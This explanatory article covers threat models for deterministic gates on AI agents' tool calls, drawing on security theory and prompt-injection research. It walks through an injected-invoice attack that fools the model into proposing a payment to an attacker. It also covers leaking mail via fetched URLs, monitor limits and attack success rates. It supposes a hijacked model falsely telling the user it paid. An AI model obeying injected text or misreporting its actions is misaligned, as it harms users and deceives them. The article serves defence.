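# Threat models for AI agent guardrails: what a deterministic runtime gate defends against and what it cannot

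## What are a deterministic runtime gate and a threat model?

A deterministic runtime gate is ordinary program code that sits between an AI agent and its tools. It checks each action the agent proposes, such as sending an email, against fixed rules and either allows or blocks it. A threat model is a written account of what a system protects, from whom, and under which assumptions. A gate needs one because even a flawless gate can stop only actions that pass through it and that its rules cover.

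An agent here is a language model running in a loop. It reads text, requests a function call, reads the result and makes its next request. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, divides an agent into the model, its memory, its tools and the outside environment that the tools reach. Some tools fetch information, and others change the environment.

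Take a personal assistant with two tools of each kind. `read_inbox` returns the user's new mail, and `fetch_page` returns the text of a web page. `send_email(to, body)` sends a message, and `transfer(to, amount)` pays money out of the user's account. The user wants three rules to hold:

- **R1:** the assistant sends and pays only to approved recipients.
- **R2:** it pays at most 500 euros a day to any one recipient.
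- **R3:** it sends and pays nothing after the user revokes access.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay this week's bills. The model requests `read_inbox`. Like every tool call, this request goes to the gate, which allows it because none of the three rules restricts reading. The surrounding program adds the new mail to the model's input, including a plumber's invoice for 180 euros. The model then requests `transfer`, with the plumber as recipient and 180 as the amount.

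No money has moved yet. The model has only written text, and other software must turn that text into a bank payment. Before that happens, the gate looks up whether the plumber is on the approved list, how much the assistant has already paid the plumber today, and whether the user has revoked access. If the call satisfies all the rules, the gate counts the 180 euros toward the plumber's daily limit and passes the call to the payment tool, and the model then reads the tool's result. If the call breaks a rule, the payment tool never runs, and the model reads a refusal instead.

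Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function of the tool's name, the arguments and the current contents of the database:

g(tool_name, args, db_state) → {allow, reject}

Their gates write nothing to the database and call no model. A rejection comes with a reason, and the agent may revise its plan. For example, the assistant could tell the user that the plumber has reached the daily limit, or it could propose a smaller sum.

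Gate designs differ in the decisions they can return. Besides allow and deny, *Agentao* (2026) has a third outcome that requires a person to confirm the call. The rules determine when confirmation is needed, but not whether the person gives it. The monitor in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) returns only "ok" or "fail" to the agent, with no data from the tool, so outside text can reach the agent only through reads. The monitor also updates its records after each step and can withdraw a tool once the agent has read something untrusted, so the assistant could lose `transfer` as soon as it opened a stranger's web page.

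When a rule limits how many times an agent can do something, it matters whether the gate records a use before or after the action runs. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to email Alice the public part of a private report, at most once. The monitor checks where the text came from, whether the address is the one that a designated directory gave for Alice, and whether any quota remains. It then deducts the send from the quota before the mail tool runs, so a failed send still uses up the quota. *ToolFence* (2026) also reserves a use before the call goes out, but restores it if there is verified evidence that the call did not execute.

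This choice matters for R2 because a bank transfer that times out may or may not have gone through. If the gate counts the transfer, the plumber may have to wait until tomorrow to be paid. If the gate restores the 180 euros to the day's allowance, it relies on the report that the transfer did not execute, and a false report lets the day's total exceed 500 euros.

### What "deterministic" promises

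The same call in the same recorded state always gets the same answer. For R2 the test is whether

paid_today(to) + amount ≤ 500.

A transfer of 250 euros to the landlord passes in the morning, when the total is zero. The same transfer fails in the afternoon if the assistant has since paid the landlord 300 euros, because the total of 550 would be over the limit. The results differ because the record of payments has changed. The record also includes the date, because if the gate read an unrecorded clock, nobody could reproduce its results later.

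Because the gate's decisions are reproducible, an engineer can replay a refused call and find the rule that refused it. The three rules use only recipients, amounts and records, not an email's tone or the model's reasoning, so a more persuasive message doesn't help its author get a call past the gate unless it changes one of those three inputs.

A deterministic gate can still give wrong answers. Reddy and his co-authors tested four gates on a benchmark of airline customer service. In their audit, the gate that checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation had a precision of 100 percent over 161 refusals. Another gate, equally deterministic, had a precision of 5 percent. If precision has its usual meaning here, about nineteen of every twenty of that gate's refusals were mistakes. The four gates together still raised the share of tasks that a small model, gpt-4o-mini, completed correctly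 from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and almost all of that gain came from the cancellation gate.

Those gates also fail open, so when a gate's own code crashes, the call goes ahead. This is defensible in a study of honest mistakes, where a crash would otherwise block good work, but it is a poor choice against an attacker, because anybody who can provoke the crash gets the call through. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), recommended the opposite default, in which the system grants access only where a rule permits it. An error then tends to cause a refusal, which people notice. *KAIJU* (2026) applies this default to agents. Its gate rejects any tool that is not on the permitted list, and unlisted tools are hidden from the planning model.

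### System prompts, classifiers and sandboxes

A gate is one kind of guardrail, which is any mechanism meant to keep an agent within bounds. The easiest guardrail to add is a sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of the user's request. A developer could write R1 there, and the model would probably obey most of the time, but nothing would check that it did. In the airline benchmark, the company's policy is a set of such instructions, and the tools carry out any well-formed call, including ones the policy forbids. Reddy's team found that 78 percent of the small model's failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool raised an error.

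A trained classifier is a second model that scores text or proposed actions as safe or suspect. It can weigh meaning, which a comparison of recipient names cannot, but it also makes errors of its own, which an attacker can search for by rewording. *AgentBouncer* (2026) combines the two approaches. It works one level below the tool call, on system calls, which are a running program's requests to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. It decides expected requests using a prepared profile and sends the rest to a language model. It stores each of the model's decisions, so a repeated request gets the same answer for the rest of the run. Because the first decision still comes from a model, AgentBouncer is not a deterministic gate by the definition used here.

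A sandbox confines a running program to certain files and network addresses. Agentao places its sandbox beneath the permission check as a separate layer. A sandbox may not distinguish a 50-euro payment to the landlord from a 5,000-euro payment to a stranger, since both are connections to the bank. A gate on tool calls can distinguish them, but it can't monitor what a tool does after it starts.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

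Prompt injection is the dominant attack in this field. An attacker gets text into the model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker can write to the agent's input, for example by adding a line to an otherwise harmless request. In the indirect form, the attacker has no direct access to the system and plants the text in something the agent will read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it against real products. It showed that web page text invisible to the human reader could steer the Bing Chat assistant in the browser's sidebar. An attacker could steer the assistant with the four tools by sending it a single email.

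Prompt injection works because a language model does not separate instructions from data, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, including both instructions and data. His example is a recruiter's system that reads a CV containing a hidden instruction to approve it. In SQL injection, an older attack, a web form passes commands to a database. Programmers fixed that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately. Filters and training can make prompt injection harder, but he thinks it may never go away entirely.

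An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions. Kim and colleagues list malicious data, such as false values for financial parameters, as a separate route of attack. A filter that looks for commands would find none in an invoice with the wrong amount.

The underlying pattern is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

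A confused deputy is a program with its own authority that someone else induces to use that authority for them. Hardy explained that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. The billing records were lost even though the operating system applied its access rule correctly.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both names a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would then have had to hand over a right to the billing file, not just its name. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks. ToolFence applies a related idea to agents by requiring each call to match an authorized capability and the sensitive arguments to come from the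 declared source. In its worked example, untrusted tool output contains the payee Mallory, and the monitor denies the payment before reserving any budget.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that designers should ask what the worst outcome would be if an attacker had direct access to the tools, then focus on safeguards outside the model that limit its actions. Gate designers therefore usually start by assuming a hijacked agent, one that proposes whatever tool calls the attacker wants. Shivakumar and colleagues make this assumption when they set out to block forbidden calls "even when the agent deliberately proposes them". The assumption is pessimistic, but it is convenient because it also covers honest mistakes and designers don't have to estimate how easily the model can be manipulated.

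### The reference monitor

The idea of putting a small checker in front of an untrusted program comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, so Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user who already had a legitimate account and could run programs. The panel proposed a reference monitor. Every time a program tries to use data, another program or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. The panel set three requirements for the monitor.

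First, the mechanism must be tamper-proof. Second, the system must always invoke it. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standards. Third, the mechanism must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The panel applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the system switched that check off while its supervisor program ran on a user's behalf, which broke the second requirement. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

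Saltzer and Schroeder named the second requirement complete mediation, a term engineers still use. The system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because someone must update the stored result when authority changes. A gate that looked up the user's permission each morning and reused it all day would violate R3 if the user revoked access at ten. KAIJU aims at complete mediation by running its gate before every tool execution, whether the call came from the original plan, a revised plan or a monitoring component. Checking every tool call still doesn't cover every effect, because an agent with a command line and the bank's web address could contact the bank directly.

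The checker must be small, but the trusted base, which is the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, is nearly always larger. Agenra has a core with machine-checked proofs, but they do not cover the Python code that translates policies, the transport of data between the two languages, the compiler, or the tools, which must do only what their descriptions declare. Agenra bars agents from changing the policy or issuing approvals, but it enforces this within a single Python process, and the barrier does not hold against arbitrary Python code. For the assistant, the language model is the only large component outside the trusted base, which includes the approved list, the record of payments, the clock and the payment tool. The payment tool must actually pay the recipient that the gate checked.

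### The parts of a threat model

Anderson's panel put the definition of threats first, before any design. For the assistant, a minimal version might read as follows.

| Part | For the assistant |
|---|---|
| Assets | The money in the account and the private contents of the mailbox |
| Attacker's aims | To move money to an account they control; to get private mail out |
| Attacker's abilities | Sends the user email and publishes web pages; at worst, chooses every tool call; cannot alter the gate or its records |
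| Trusted base | The gate, the approved list, the payment record, the clock, the revocation switch, the tools and the software that passes calls to them |
| Assumptions | Every email and payment passes through the gate, and the gate handles one call at a time |
| Scope | No email or payment breaks R1, R2 or R3, even if the agent is hijacked |
| Non-goals | For example, a false or damaging message to an approved recipient |

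A mechanism's scope is the set of attacks, assets and conditions for which its designer claims protection. A non-goal is a threat that the designer states the mechanism does not address. Anderson's report gives an early example. Its reference monitor depends on correct user identification, physical protection of the building and communication lines, and working hardware, but the report states explicitly that the concept does not cover these.

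Kim and colleagues sort attackers by their access: external attackers can only alter what the agent reads, user-level attackers can write to its input, and internal attackers can reach components such as the model or its memory. For a gate, it matters more whether an attacker can change the lists and other sources that its rules rely on. An attacker who has corrupted the model counts as internal in this scheme, but gains no more than the hijacked-agent assumption already allows for. An attacker who can add one name to the approved list defeats R1 without touching the model. Similarly, Shivakumar and colleagues note that if the directory their monitor looks up is compromised, it can supply the wrong address even though the monitor applies its rule correctly.

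The gate may fail to enforce its rules if one of its assumptions is false. If it handled two calls at once, two transfers of 300 euros to the plumber could each find a total of zero and pass, for 600 in all. R3 has a similar problem. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that when an owner revokes access to a file in use, letting the current user finish may be unacceptable, and cutting the user off may be badly disruptive. The gap is shorter with payments, but the user may still revoke access after the gate has allowed a transfer and before the bank has carried it out. R3 as worded forbids that payment, but a gate that checks only once, before the tool runs, cannot cancel it. The designer must either build a way to cancel it or restate R3 as a rule about what the gate allows after revocation.

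## Which rules can a gate enforce at all?

R3 needed rewording because a gate makes a single, irreversible decision before the tool runs. The same limit makes whole classes of rules unenforceable, however carefully the gate is programmed. Theorists of program monitoring worked out much of the boundary between enforceable and unenforceable rules before language models existed, and most of their results apply to agents.

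The central idea is the safety property. An agent's history is the sequence of actions it has carried out. A rule is a safety property if every history that breaks it contains a bad prefix, which is a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant. R3 is a safety property because once the assistant has paid somebody after the user revoked access, nothing it does later makes that history compliant. R1 and R2 are safety properties for the same reason. The term is technical and doesn't depend on how much harm a rule prevents, so a rule that every email must open with "Dear" would also be a safety property.

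A gate cannot enforce the rule "The assistant eventually answers every email." If a message is still unanswered tonight, the reply may come tomorrow, and the same is true every night after that. An assistant that never replies breaks the rule, but there is no particular day on which the violation becomes final.

### Schneider's theorem

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The proof covers every mechanism that watches a program's steps and halts the program when the next step would break the rule, including firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor.

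The proof starts from how little information such a monitor has, which is one run of the program up to the present moment. It has to judge that run on its own, without comparing it to other runs that the program might have made. It has no information about the future either, and the program may stop at any time, so the monitor can't let a breach through in the hope that a later step will put things right. And if it is going to reject a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Write P for the set of compliant histories, σ for a history and σ[..i] for its first i steps. Together these conditions give:

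if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ.

That is the definition of a safety property in symbols, with σ[..i] as the bad prefix.

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file, and from then on halts the program if it tries to send a message. R3 has the same form, with the revocation in place of the file read. Rules of this kind also combine easily, because a designer can run separate monitors for R1, R2 and R3 one after another, and a call that passes all of them satisfies all three rules.

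Some safety properties are still unenforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. The breach happens at a definite moment, but the monitor can't prevent it because it can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, adds this limit to the theory by distinguishing actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The assistant's gate can prevent a transfer, but it can't enforce a rule that the assistant pays each invoice within 14 days. It can detect the breach on day 15, but it can't stop the deadline from passing or make the model propose a payment.

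### Edit automata

In *Edit Automata* (2003; journal version 2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker asked what a monitor gains if it can do more than halt the program. They treated the monitor as an editor of the program's stream of actions. Some monitors can drop actions, others can insert them, and an edit automaton can do both, so it can hold an action back and insert it later.

They set two standards for any monitor. It is sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the rule. Without the transparency requirement, the problem would be trivial, because a monitor that blocks everything is sound for almost any rule.

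Editing helps when two different sequences of actions have the same effect. Suppose users must authenticate when they log in, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated one alone. A monitor that can only halt the program may make a mistake whichever way it handles the unauthenticated login. If it allows the login, the authenticated one may never follow, and if it halts the program, it may stop a run that was about to comply. A monitor that can drop actions avoids both mistakes by dropping the unauthenticated login. If an authenticated login follows, the effect is unchanged, and if none follows, no forbidden login has taken place.

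Ligatti and colleagues proved that the ability to drop and insert actions adds nothing under two conditions: the monitor must pass on each compliant action before it considers the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions. The monitor can then enforce only safety properties. An agent with tools nearly meets both conditions, because the model usually needs a tool's result before it can choose its next request, and a hijacked agent may request anything.

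### What a gate's memory must recognise

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapted this theory to agents, using an email and payments assistant much like the one here. The first theorem in the paper states exactly which policies a deterministic gate can enforce:

a gate can enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π].

P is any policy that at least one history satisfies. Good(P) is the set of finite histories that contain no bad prefix. Π is a fixed list of yes/no facts that the gate can look up, such as whether a recipient is approved. T is the set of comparisons that the rules may use, such as "these two names are equal" or "this total is at most 500". RA stands for register automata, simple machines with a fixed number of states, a fixed number of slots for stored values, and counters, such as one per recipient. Here, a gate "enforces" a policy if it is both sound and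 transparent. In words, a gate can enforce a policy if every breach has a bad prefix and the gate's memory is enough to distinguish good histories from bad ones.

One half of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate runs the machine that recognises good histories, and before each action it checks which state the action would put the machine in. It refuses the action exactly when that state is bad.

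The other half shows that a gate can enforce nothing beyond safety properties, and Ray illustrates this with the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Suppose the agent proposes a payment. If the gate refuses, it blocks an agent that would have paid and then confirmed, so the gate isn't transparent. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, so the gate isn't sound. An agent that will confirm and one that won't have the same history when the gate decides, so a deterministic gate must treat them alike, and deciding at random doesn't help either.

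An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. Ray's gate can't hold the payment, because it has to answer while the call is waiting, and nobody can recall the money once the bank has sent it. The problem would go away if payments were only drafts until somebody confirmed them. Designers can often get the same protection by requiring confirmation first. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and to enforce it the gate needs to store only which payments somebody has confirmed.

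Some gates can replace a proposed action with a milder one, such as a smaller transfer. Ray proves that this may make the gate less disruptive but doesn't let it enforce any new policies. Passing the decision to a person, as Agentao does, is equivalent only if that person always chooses an action that keeps the history good. Ray makes no claim about a person who makes mistakes.

The theorem takes the facts in Π as given, including the approved list.

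### The daily limit, worked by hand

R2 allows at most 500 euros a day to any one recipient. Suppose the assistant proposes four transfers to the plumber on the same day.

| Proposed transfer | Total so far | Total if allowed | Decision | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 200 | allow | 200 |
| 250 | 200 | 450 | allow | 450 |
| 100 | 450 | 550 | refuse | 450 |
| 50 | 450 | 500 | allow | 500 |

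The refused transfer leaves the total unchanged, so the smaller one after it is still within the limit. The history "200, 250, 100" is a bad prefix, and the gate prevents it by refusing the transfer of 100.

A gate that checks each call in isolation cannot detect the breach. All four amounts are below 500, so a "no transfer above 500" rule would pass them all, and the plumber would receive 600 euros. Lowering the per-call limit to 100 euros would block the first two payments, which are legitimate, and still allow six payments of 100.

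To catch the breach, the gate must keep a separate running total for each recipient on each day. A new day starts a new total at zero, so the gate never has to reset anything. In Ray's version, a trusted clock attaches the date to each transfer. If the agent supplied the date, a hijacked agent could get a fresh allowance by naming another day. Amounts must also be non-negative, since a transfer of minus 100 euros would lower the total and make room for more spending. For R3, the gate only needs to store one yes/no flag, which the revocation sets.

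Enforcing a set of rules is easier than analysing it in advance. A designer might want a tool that checks whether a set of rules can ever refuse anything, since rules that never refuse anything are probably a mistake. Ray shows that no such tool can work for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up and can be tested for zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will halt.

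The check is possible for spending caps, quotas and revocation. Once a total exceeds a cap of 500, it stays above the cap, so the tool can treat 501 and 9,000 as the same value. Each recipient's total is also independent of the others, so the tool needs to examine only one recipient. A rule that restores allowance after a failed transfer, as ToolFence does, needs a total that can go down, and Ray's positive result doesn't cover it.

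### Rules that depend on meaning

Many rules that people want depend on what a text means. In Ray's example, the assistant must never email personal data to a recipient who isn't on the approved list. This rule is a safety property, and a gate could enforce it perfectly if Π contained the fact "this body contains personal data". No list or counter supplies that fact, so a judge has to estimate it. The judge is usually a language model that reads the proposed action and returns a risk score, and the gate blocks the call if the score reaches a threshold.

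The judge can make two kinds of error. A false block stops a compliant action, and a miss lets a violation through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. Ray's second theorem describes the best available trade-off:

B*(β) = roc(β),

where β is the share of violations that the designer is willing to miss, and B* is the smallest share of compliant actions that any gate must then block. The function roc depends only on the information that the gate has when it decides. The result comes from a 1933 theorem by Neyman and Pearson, who showed that the best test compares how likely the evidence would be under each of the two possibilities. No cleverer prompt or combination of checks can beat this curve using the same information. Better information may lower it.

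Ray's simulated judge gives compliant actions scores that are normally distributed around 0 and violations scores that are normally distributed around 2.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. To miss no more than 5 percent of violations, a gate using these scores must block about 20 percent of compliant actions. To miss no more than 1 percent, it must block about 43 percent. Even at a 1 percent miss rate, an agent that makes 20 forbidden attempts has about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of getting at least one through, assuming the gate's errors are independent.

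Ray also tested 23 real judges, including open and commercial language models and dedicated safety classifiers. Each scored the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. Of these, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. The probability that a judge scored a random attacker's goal above a random user task ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Larger models weren't consistently better.

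Ray set each judge's threshold to meet a target miss rate. With a target of 5 percent, all 23 gates had to block everything. This result is weak evidence about the judges, because the procedure needs at least 19 known violations to reach 5 percent, and each half of the data had only 17 or 18. With a target of 10 percent, Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model that Ray used as the reference, missed about 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of the legitimate tasks. With a target of 20 percent, it missed 14 percent of violations, but the estimate was too uncertain to show that it met the target.

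These figures probably understate how well judges would perform in use. The judges saw each instruction without the conversation or the tool results, and the correct label depended on who had written the instruction, which the text didn't always reveal. On a smaller set of 60 tool calls that Ray assembled, a judge with 7 billion parameters missed 6 percent of violations and wrongly blocked 3 percent of compliant calls. A judge's error rates therefore have to be measured on the kind of violation it will face, and they hold only while nobody is trying to fool it.

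### How refusals change the agent's behaviour

The frontier theorem assumes that the gate's decisions don't affect what the agent proposes next. In practice they do, because the model reads the refusal and tries something else. Ray gives an example of two agents that behave identically without a gate and get identical scores from the judge. After a refusal, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. The second agent needs a gate that intervenes more often, but testing the agents without a gate would not reveal this difference.

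Ray measured the effect by running a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with different gates. Without a gate, attacks succeeded in 45 episodes. A gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge cut this to 4, but it blocked 78 percent of all calls, and the agent completed 18 percent of user tasks, down from 25 percent. On the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, completion fell from 26 to 16 percent. A more lenient gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 12 percent of calls, and 30 attacks still succeeded, a reduction that could be due to chance.

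Ray then repeated 389 of the episodes and compared them in pairs. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent, and 5 succeeded only when it was present. With the lenient gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking can steer an agent into a different attack. That is plausible, but the model's answers weren't fully repeatable. Without a gate, successful attacks in these episodes fell from 45 in the first run to 38 in the second, so some of the apparent new attacks may be due to chance.

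For a rule like R2, the agent's reaction to a refusal affects only how useful the assistant is. Ray's first theorem holds however the agent chooses its next proposal, even if it exploits earlier refusals. If the gate refuses a transfer of 100 euros, the agent may try 50 or give up on the task, but the total stays at or below 500.

### Secrets and comparisons between histories

A user might also want a guarantee that nothing in the private mailbox influences what the assistant tells outsiders. Even a perfect judge couldn't check this rule by looking at one history at a time.

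Suppose the mailbox may contain a letter from a clinic, and the assistant emails the landlord to offer a day for a repair visit. One possible assistant always offers Tuesday. Another offers Tuesday if the letter is there and Thursday if it isn't, so a landlord who knows how it works can tell from the day whether the letter is there. When the letter is there, both assistants produce exactly the same history, but only the second leaks a secret, so no verdict based on that history alone can be right for both. Telling them apart requires knowing what the assistant would have written without the letter.

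For an assistant that always responds the same way to the same inputs, the rule is:

for all h₁, h₂ ∈ H, if pub_in(h₁) = pub_in(h₂), then pub_out(h₁) = pub_out(h₂).

H is the set of all histories the assistant could produce, pub_in is everything in a history's input that isn't secret, and pub_out is what outsiders receive. The rule compares pairs of histories, whereas a safety property tests each history separately. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the name hyperproperty for a requirement on the whole set of possible histories. Since an ordinary property is a set of histories, a hyperproperty is a set of such sets.

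Blocking can even cause a leak. An assistant that answers "yes" or "no" at random reveals nothing about the letter. But if a gate blocks "no" whenever the letter is present, anyone who receives a "no" can conclude that there is no letter. Schneider pointed out that ruling out some histories never breaks a safety property but can break a rule about information flow.

A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies the one it can't check. Schneider's ban on sending after reading a file is such a rule. It would forbid the assistant from sending any email once it had opened the inbox. If email were the only way to reach outsiders, nothing in the mailbox could then influence what they received. But the assistant also couldn't answer the plumber, even with a message that had nothing to do with the clinic. Labels that track where data came from can narrow the ban, though it still blocks some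 harmless messages.

The definition of "send" must also cover every way a message can get out, and Schneider warned that some of these may be hard to find. For example, the assistant can leak text from the mailbox through `fetch_page` by including it in the address it requests, which the website's owner receives.

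## What does a gate guarantee when an agent follows injected instructions?

A gate on tool calls limits which actions can follow an injected instruction, but it doesn't stop the model from reading the instruction or obeying it. The assistant's gate is guaranteed to block any email or payment that breaks R1, R2 or R3, whatever text the agent reads and whatever calls the model proposes. This guarantee depends on the assumptions and the trusted base set out in the assistant's threat model.

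In symbols, under those assumptions:

for every model M and every input x, history(M, x) ∈ P.

P is again the set of compliant histories, and history(M, x) is the sequence of actions that the gate lets through. The statement holds for every model, so it still holds if we switch to one that follows injected instructions more often.

The chance that one particular call runs is

Pr(the call runs) = Pr(the model proposes it) × g,

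where g is 1 if the rules permit the call in the current state and 0 if they don't. A perfect injection raises the chance of a proposal to 1. If the rules forbid the call, the product is still 0. If the rules permit it, the gate adds no protection, and the outcome depends entirely on the model.

### An injected invoice, step by step

Suppose an attacker knows who the user's plumber is and emails an invoice in the plumber's name. The invoice lists the attacker's account number as the plumber's new one and includes a note to the assistant claiming that the user has already approved the change. The user then asks the assistant to pay this week's bills.

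1. The model requests `read_inbox`. The gate allows the call, because no rule restricts reading.
2. The surrounding program adds the new mail to the model's input, including the attacker's line. The gate doesn't examine it.
3. The model believes the line and requests `transfer`, with the new account as recipient and 180 as the amount. The injection has now worked on the model.
4. The gate looks for the new account on the approved list, doesn't find it, and refuses the call under R1. The email's claim of approval has no effect, because the gate doesn't consult emails.
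5. The payment tool never runs. The model reads the refusal and chooses its next request.

Step 4 works only if the approved list contains account numbers. If it contained names, and the model supplied the account number separately, a payment to "the plumber" would pass the check and go to the attacker.

The attacker's text is still in the model's input after the refusal. If the model requests the same transfer again, the gate will refuse it again, and it will refuse a transfer of 50 euros to that account for the same reason. But the model could send a misleading email to the landlord, who is an approved recipient. It could also tell the user that it has paid the plumber. The gate doesn't check that reply because it isn't a tool call.

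### What the model has already read

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) explains that it does not rely on a gate alone because a gate acts only when the model requests a tool, and by then the model has read the injected text and reasoned about it. The text may already have changed the agent's plan and what it tells the user.

The researchers tested OpenClaw, an agent for everyday work on a user's machine, with real email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts that they controlled. Their 169 attacks arrived through seven channels and had five goals, such as forwarding a summary of private mail or disabling the firewall. Without the added defence, between 10.7 percent (Claude Opus 4.6) and 29.6 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the attacks succeeded. All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against all five models. The researchers traced this at least partly to OpenClaw's own code, which labels group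 messages as coming from the user but gives tool results a separate label. A stronger model couldn't easily correct for this, because it received a stranger's message labelled as the user's.

The defence has two layers. The first is a filter that compares incoming text with fixed patterns, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, before the model reads it. The second is a gate that allows a call, blocks it, or sends it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, the two layers together reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 27.2 percent to zero.

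Zhao and colleagues got that zero with seven custom rules written for the resources that their attacks targeted, and they say that it isn't a general safety claim. They also count a call sent to human review as intercepted, so the zero holds only if the reviewer refuses every such call. In ordinary tasks, the gate sent only eight of 899 tool calls to review and blocked one. But many of the tools in those tasks fell outside the custom rules, and a stricter set would probably interrupt more work.

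All five goals in LivePI require an action, but an attacker may only want the agent to give the user a false answer. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured this separately, testing seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks with up to 64 attack attempts per task. Against Claude Sonnet 5, attackers achieved 40.57 percent of the goals that needed only a changed answer and 7.90 percent of those that needed a change to an application's state. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43 and 28.52 percent. A gate could refuse some of the state changes, but a false answer reaches the user without passing through it.

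### One attempt and a hundred attempts

Defences inside the model, such as training it to ignore injected instructions, lower the chance that it proposes the attacker's call. That chance usually stays above zero, so the more times an attacker can try, the more likely the model is to propose the call at least once.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports how often attacks succeeded against the company's model Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The success rate was about 0.1 percent for a single attempt and about 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker uses earlier failures to improve the next attempt.

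If every attempt had an independent 0.1 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent.

The measured figure is lower, and one likely reason is that attacks always fail in some situations but succeed fairly quickly in others. Suppose that an attack has a 1 percent chance of success per attempt in one situation out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1 percent, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 0.1 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 6.3 percent, of situations. Rounding could also explain the gap, because a true single-attempt rate of 0.055 percent rounds to 0.1 percent but would give about 5.4 percent after 100 attempts, even if the attempts were independent.

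Other figures show more clearly that attempts aren't independent. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38 percent after ten and 99 percent after 100. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a test with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded, but 13 of the scenarios had at least one success. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 27 would have. The 13 out of 40 is more useful to a defender because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

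The newest models resist injection much better than their predecessors. In the same coding test, 7.03 percent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. On a separate benchmark of indirect injection, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2 percent for a single attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts, compared with 3.1 and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These benchmark figures can't be compared directly with those for Opus 4.7 because the attacks were different. Anthropic's September system card describes Claude Fable 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the indirect injection benchmark.

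A low attack success rate in one setting may not carry over to another. Without additional safeguards, 0.45 percent of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in Anthropic's coding test and 29.7 percent succeeded in its browser test. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports the opposite pattern for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of 140 handwritten multi-step browser attacks succeeded against them, but malicious skill files succeeded at rates of up to 100 percent on a coding benchmark.

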